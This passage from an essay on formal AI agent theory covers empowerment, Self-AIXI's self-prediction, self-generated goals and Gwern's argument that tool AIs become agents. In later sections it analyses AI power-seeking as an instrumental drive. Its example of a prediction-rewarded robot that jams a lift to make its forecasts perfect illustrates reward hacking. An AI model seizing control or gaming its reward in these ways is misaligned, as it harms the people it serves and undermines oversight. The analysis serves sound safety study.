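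None of these calculations needs a separate self-model. The robot needs a list of its possible actions and the probability of each observation after each action, and its planner already uses both.

### Telling its own effects from other causes

To measure its control, an agent has to know what its actions cause, and its records can be misleading about this. Suppose the robot presses a wall switch at nine every morning, just as the corridor lights come on. In its log, every press coincides with the lights coming on. But if a timer controls the lights, pressing the switch has no effect on them and doesn't add to the robot's empowerment.

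The robot can find out whether the timer or the switch turns on the lights by skipping one press. If it thinks the two causes are equally likely, this test provides one bit of information. The robot's world model has to distinguish "the lights come on at nine" from "the lights come on if I press", so it must represent the robot's actions as something the robot can vary. The model already does this if it predicts observations from the history and the chosen action, as p(o | h, a) does.

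The problem is harder when an agent's effects pass through other people. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that navigation apps seem only to list routes, but they change the traffic because drivers follow their advice. An app that sends a thousand cars down a side street may then record the street as slow. To avoid this mistake, its traffic model has to include the app's own advice as a cause of congestion. Although this is a fact about the app, the model can store it alongside other causes, such as roadworks and the weather.

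### An agent that predicts its own actions

The clearest case of a separate self-model in a formal specification is Self-AIXI. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed it as an alternative to AIXI, which plans by searching through every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI searches only over its next action and predicts what it will do after that. It chooses

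a<sub>t</sub> = argmax<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>π</sub> ω(π | h) Σ<sub>ν</sub> w(ν | h) Q(h, a; π, ν).

Here w(ν | h) is the weight the agent gives to environment ν after history *h*, and ω(π | h) is the weight it gives to the hypothesis that it follows policy π. Q is the expected reward if the agent takes action *a* now in environment ν and then follows π. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update *w* from what it observes and ω from what it does.

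This could supply the probability ε that the robot will wrongly take the lift after a failed trial. Suppose the robot considers two descriptions of itself, careful and careless, equally likely. A careful robot always takes the ramp after a failed trial, and a careless one does so half the time. The robot starts with an ε of 0.25, which makes the trial worth about 0.026 per later delivery. If it then takes the ramp after each of three failed trials, the probability that it is careful rises to 8/9, ε falls to about 0.056, and the trial becomes worth about 0.048 per later delivery.

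Self-AIXI also improves on the behavior it predicts for itself. It always picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if it had predicted that it might do something worse. That choice becomes evidence about how it behaves, so it expects itself to make better choices in future. Catt and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will find.

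Self-AIXI's expected performance has been proved to approach AIXI's under several assumptions, including that the real environment and Self-AIXI's own policy are both among the possibilities it considers. The proof also needs a technical condition that Self-AIXI is conjectured to meet. In tests of simplified versions that a computer can run, the self-predicting agent beat the planning agent in three environments and equalled it in two.

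*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) agrees with an earlier criticism that some of the proof's assumptions are unjustified. It proposes that Self-AIXI should act at random with a small probability τ, and proves that this version eventually comes close to optimal behaviour. However, this random exploration ignores the value of information. If τ were 5% and the robot had two routes, it would keep making at least 2.5% of its deliveries by lift forever, however dangerous the lift turned out to be.

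A designer who adds a self-model also has to decide how the agent should treat what its choices reveal about it. Suppose taking the lift today would be evidence that the robot is careless and that its later deliveries will therefore go badly. Evidential decision theory would have the robot count this against taking the lift, while causal decision theory would have it consider only what the ride would bring about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that one way of defining the action values would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for its next step.

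Catt and colleagues think the separation helps safety because engineers can examine the agent's beliefs about its own policy apart from its beliefs about the environment, though they note that this benefit disappears if the self-predictor is a black box. But an agent doesn't need a separate self-model to choose well, since AIXI, the standard Self-AIXI is measured against, has none. Self-AIXI uses its self-model to predict its future actions instead of searching through them. The model covers only those actions, so it doesn't represent damage. It doesn't give the agent goals either, since the rewards still come from outside.

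### Whether universal agents seek empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent like Self-AIXI also seeks control. They add a term to its choice rule that penalises differences between the best policy π\* and the agent's prediction of its own policy, ζ. Catt and colleagues' definition has no such term, and Hayashi and Takahashi recover that definition by setting the term's weight to zero. They then derive

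variational empowerment = I(actions; later history) − E[ Σ D(π\* ‖ ζ) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the planned steps. As the agent learns, its predicted policy approaches the best one and D falls to zero, so variational empowerment rises. They conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI approaches, maximises empowerment too.

The conclusion is stronger than the equation supports. When D reaches zero, variational empowerment equals the first term, but that term can still be small. If both doors of the robot's room are locked, the robot can predict its own policy perfectly and still have no control over where it will be. Better self-prediction makes the estimate of control more accurate, but doesn't itself give the robot more control.

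Hayashi and Takahashi also use the argument to explain why an AI might seek power. The usual explanation is that resources and options help it earn reward later. They propose a second reason, a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, which could operate even when control brings no extra reward. They warn that this could apply to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

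The room with two doors shows why the two parts of that drive need separate treatment. A curious robot has a reason to keep a door open only until it has learned what is behind it, while a robot that seeks empowerment has a reason to keep it open indefinitely. The warning about an AI scientist is still reasonable, because a scientist with a whole universe to study won't run out of uses for laboratories and computers. But that scientist would seek control as a means to knowledge, so this resembles the usual explanation with knowledge in place of reward. Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments that could separate the two parts of the drive.

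### Goals that come from experience

Expected value of information depends on a utility function, u(a, θ). If the robot is indifferent between all outcomes, every training activity is worth zero, because no discovery could lead to a better choice. An agent can use the calculation to decide what to learn given its goals, but not to choose its first goal. A designer who uses information gain instead doesn't have to specify a task, but has still given the agent one fixed goal, to reduce its uncertainty. Empowerment is also, in effect, one fixed goal.

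In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) tried to have an agent form preferences from its own experience, to model how infants begin to reach for things without a reward. Their simulated agent has arms that can feel touch. It learns how often it has had each pattern of sensations, and it prefers the familiar ones. They call this learned record the self-prior. When a sticker appears on the agent's left arm, the sensation doesn't match the self-prior, and the agent reaches for the sticker with its right hand.

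The model uses active inference, in which the designer ordinarily supplies the distribution of preferred observations. Kim and colleagues split this distribution into a fixed part and a learned part, so the expected free energy becomes

G ≈ −E[ log P<sub>fixed</sub>(o) ] − E[ log P<sub>self</sub>(o) ] − information gain − variety of actions.

P<sub>fixed</sub> covers whatever the agent needs for survival, and P<sub>self</sub> is the self-prior. The simpler of the two versions leaves out P<sub>fixed</sub> and stores the self-prior as a frequency table that starts with every observation equally likely.

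Suppose the agent has felt a bare arm 98 times and a sticker twice. Its preference for the bare arm is then log<sub>2</sub>(0.98 ÷ 0.02), or about 5.6 bits. If the sticker stayed on for another 96 observations, the two sensations would be equally familiar and the preference would vanish.

No external reward causes the reaching. Kim and colleagues present the model as also working without any information gain to aim for, although its formula still contains an information-gain term. Their explanation of the reaching, though, depends on the self-prior. The agent reaches because the sticker feels unfamiliar, whereas an agent driven only by information gain would lose interest once it had identified the sticker.

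The self-prior is a separate component that represents how the agent's body usually feels, so it counts as a small self-model. But the same calculation would work on a record of anything. If the delivery robot kept a table of how corridors usually look, it would come to prefer clear corridors and might move a box left in one. This would be a new goal formed without a self-model.

### What self-generated goals leave open

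An agent that forms its own goal can value information by how much it helps with that goal, even when nobody has assigned a task. Once the robot prefers clear corridors, it has a reason to find out which cupboard the boxes belong in. One simple rule for forming goals could also produce different goals in different buildings, so the designer wouldn't have to foresee each one.

The designer still chooses the rule, though. Kim and colleagues' agent didn't choose to prefer the familiar, and an agent that selects its goals by learning progress didn't choose that standard. The second kind of agent also usually draws its goals from a set that somebody defined. A table of frequencies is enough for an agent to "set its own goals" if that means its goals depend on its experience. If it means that the agent chose the standard by which it forms goals, the agent would have needed an earlier standard to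 make that choice.

A mechanism that generates goals can generate bad ones. If 60% of the robot's past deliveries had been late, a self-prior over its delivery record would make it prefer late deliveries.

The robot also needs a way to compare possible goals. If it judges each goal by how well it could achieve that goal, "stand still" beats "deliver parcels on time", because it can stand still every time. If it judges them by its present goals, it will adopt a new one only when doing so helps it deliver parcels on time. A more detailed self-model would improve the robot's forecasts of what it would do under each goal, but wouldn't determine which forecast it should prefer.

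### Choosing data as a form of agency

Gwern suggests that these distinctions may matter less than they seem, because choosing what to learn from is already a kind of agency. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could be a tool, like a map program that scores routes and displays the best one but never acts. Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can choose its data, its computing time, and even parts of its own design. On this view, agency consists of many small decisions, and people who want capable tools will keep letting them make more of these decisions.

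A learner that chooses its data can learn from far fewer tests. Suppose, for example, that the robot wants to find the heaviest parcel its arm can lift, to the nearest gram, and knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1,024 grams. If each test uses a weight halfway between the heaviest success and the lightest failure, ten tests are enough. With randomly chosen weights, narrowing the range that far would take about two thousand tests on average. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed by a learner that picks them grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy it wants.

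Gwern's other evidence includes AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves in Go and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play exposed it to positions that weren't in its human examples. Self-play also changed the program's objective from predicting moves to winning, so its choice of data can't explain all of the improvement. Gwern accepts that such systems are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently.

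The choices that Gwern lists depend on different kinds of facts:

| What the program chooses | What a good choice depends on |
|---|---|
| Which part of an image to process | Which parts matter for the answer |
| How long to keep computing | How much more computing would improve the answer |
| Which examples to train on | Where its predictions are uncertain, or how training would change them |
| Its learning rate or network design | How the learner would respond to the change |
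| Which experiment to run | What the world might do in response |

A program can make good choices about computing time, training and design without a separate self-model, even though these choices depend on facts about the learner. The robot that tests its arm is learning about itself, but it needs only a range of weights that might be its limit. A program that tries fifty network designs and keeps the best doesn't need to predict how each one will do. Predictions become useful when there are too many possibilities to try.

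Gwern's argument therefore supports the view that a drive to learn can make a system an agent, in a modest sense, without a separate model of itself. It doesn't follow that the system has the other things people expect of an agent. An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat makes a sensible choice about its own training if it requests more photographs of cats. But it may have no influence on anything outside its data, and its designer chose its goal of telling cats from dogs.

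Gwern also argues that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, so a system that controls its own learning can gain by controlling more of what lies outside it. He lists a risk described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an AI that only answers questions might simplify the world to make its questions easier. If the robot is rewarded for accurate predictions, it could jam the lift on the ground floor and then predict the lift's position perfectly. Information gain wouldn't reward this, because the robot would learn nothing more from a jammed lift, and a robot that values deliveries would jam the lift only if that made more parcels arrive on time. To work out that jamming the lift would increase its reward, the robot rewarded for accuracy needs only a world model that predicts what a jammed lift does.
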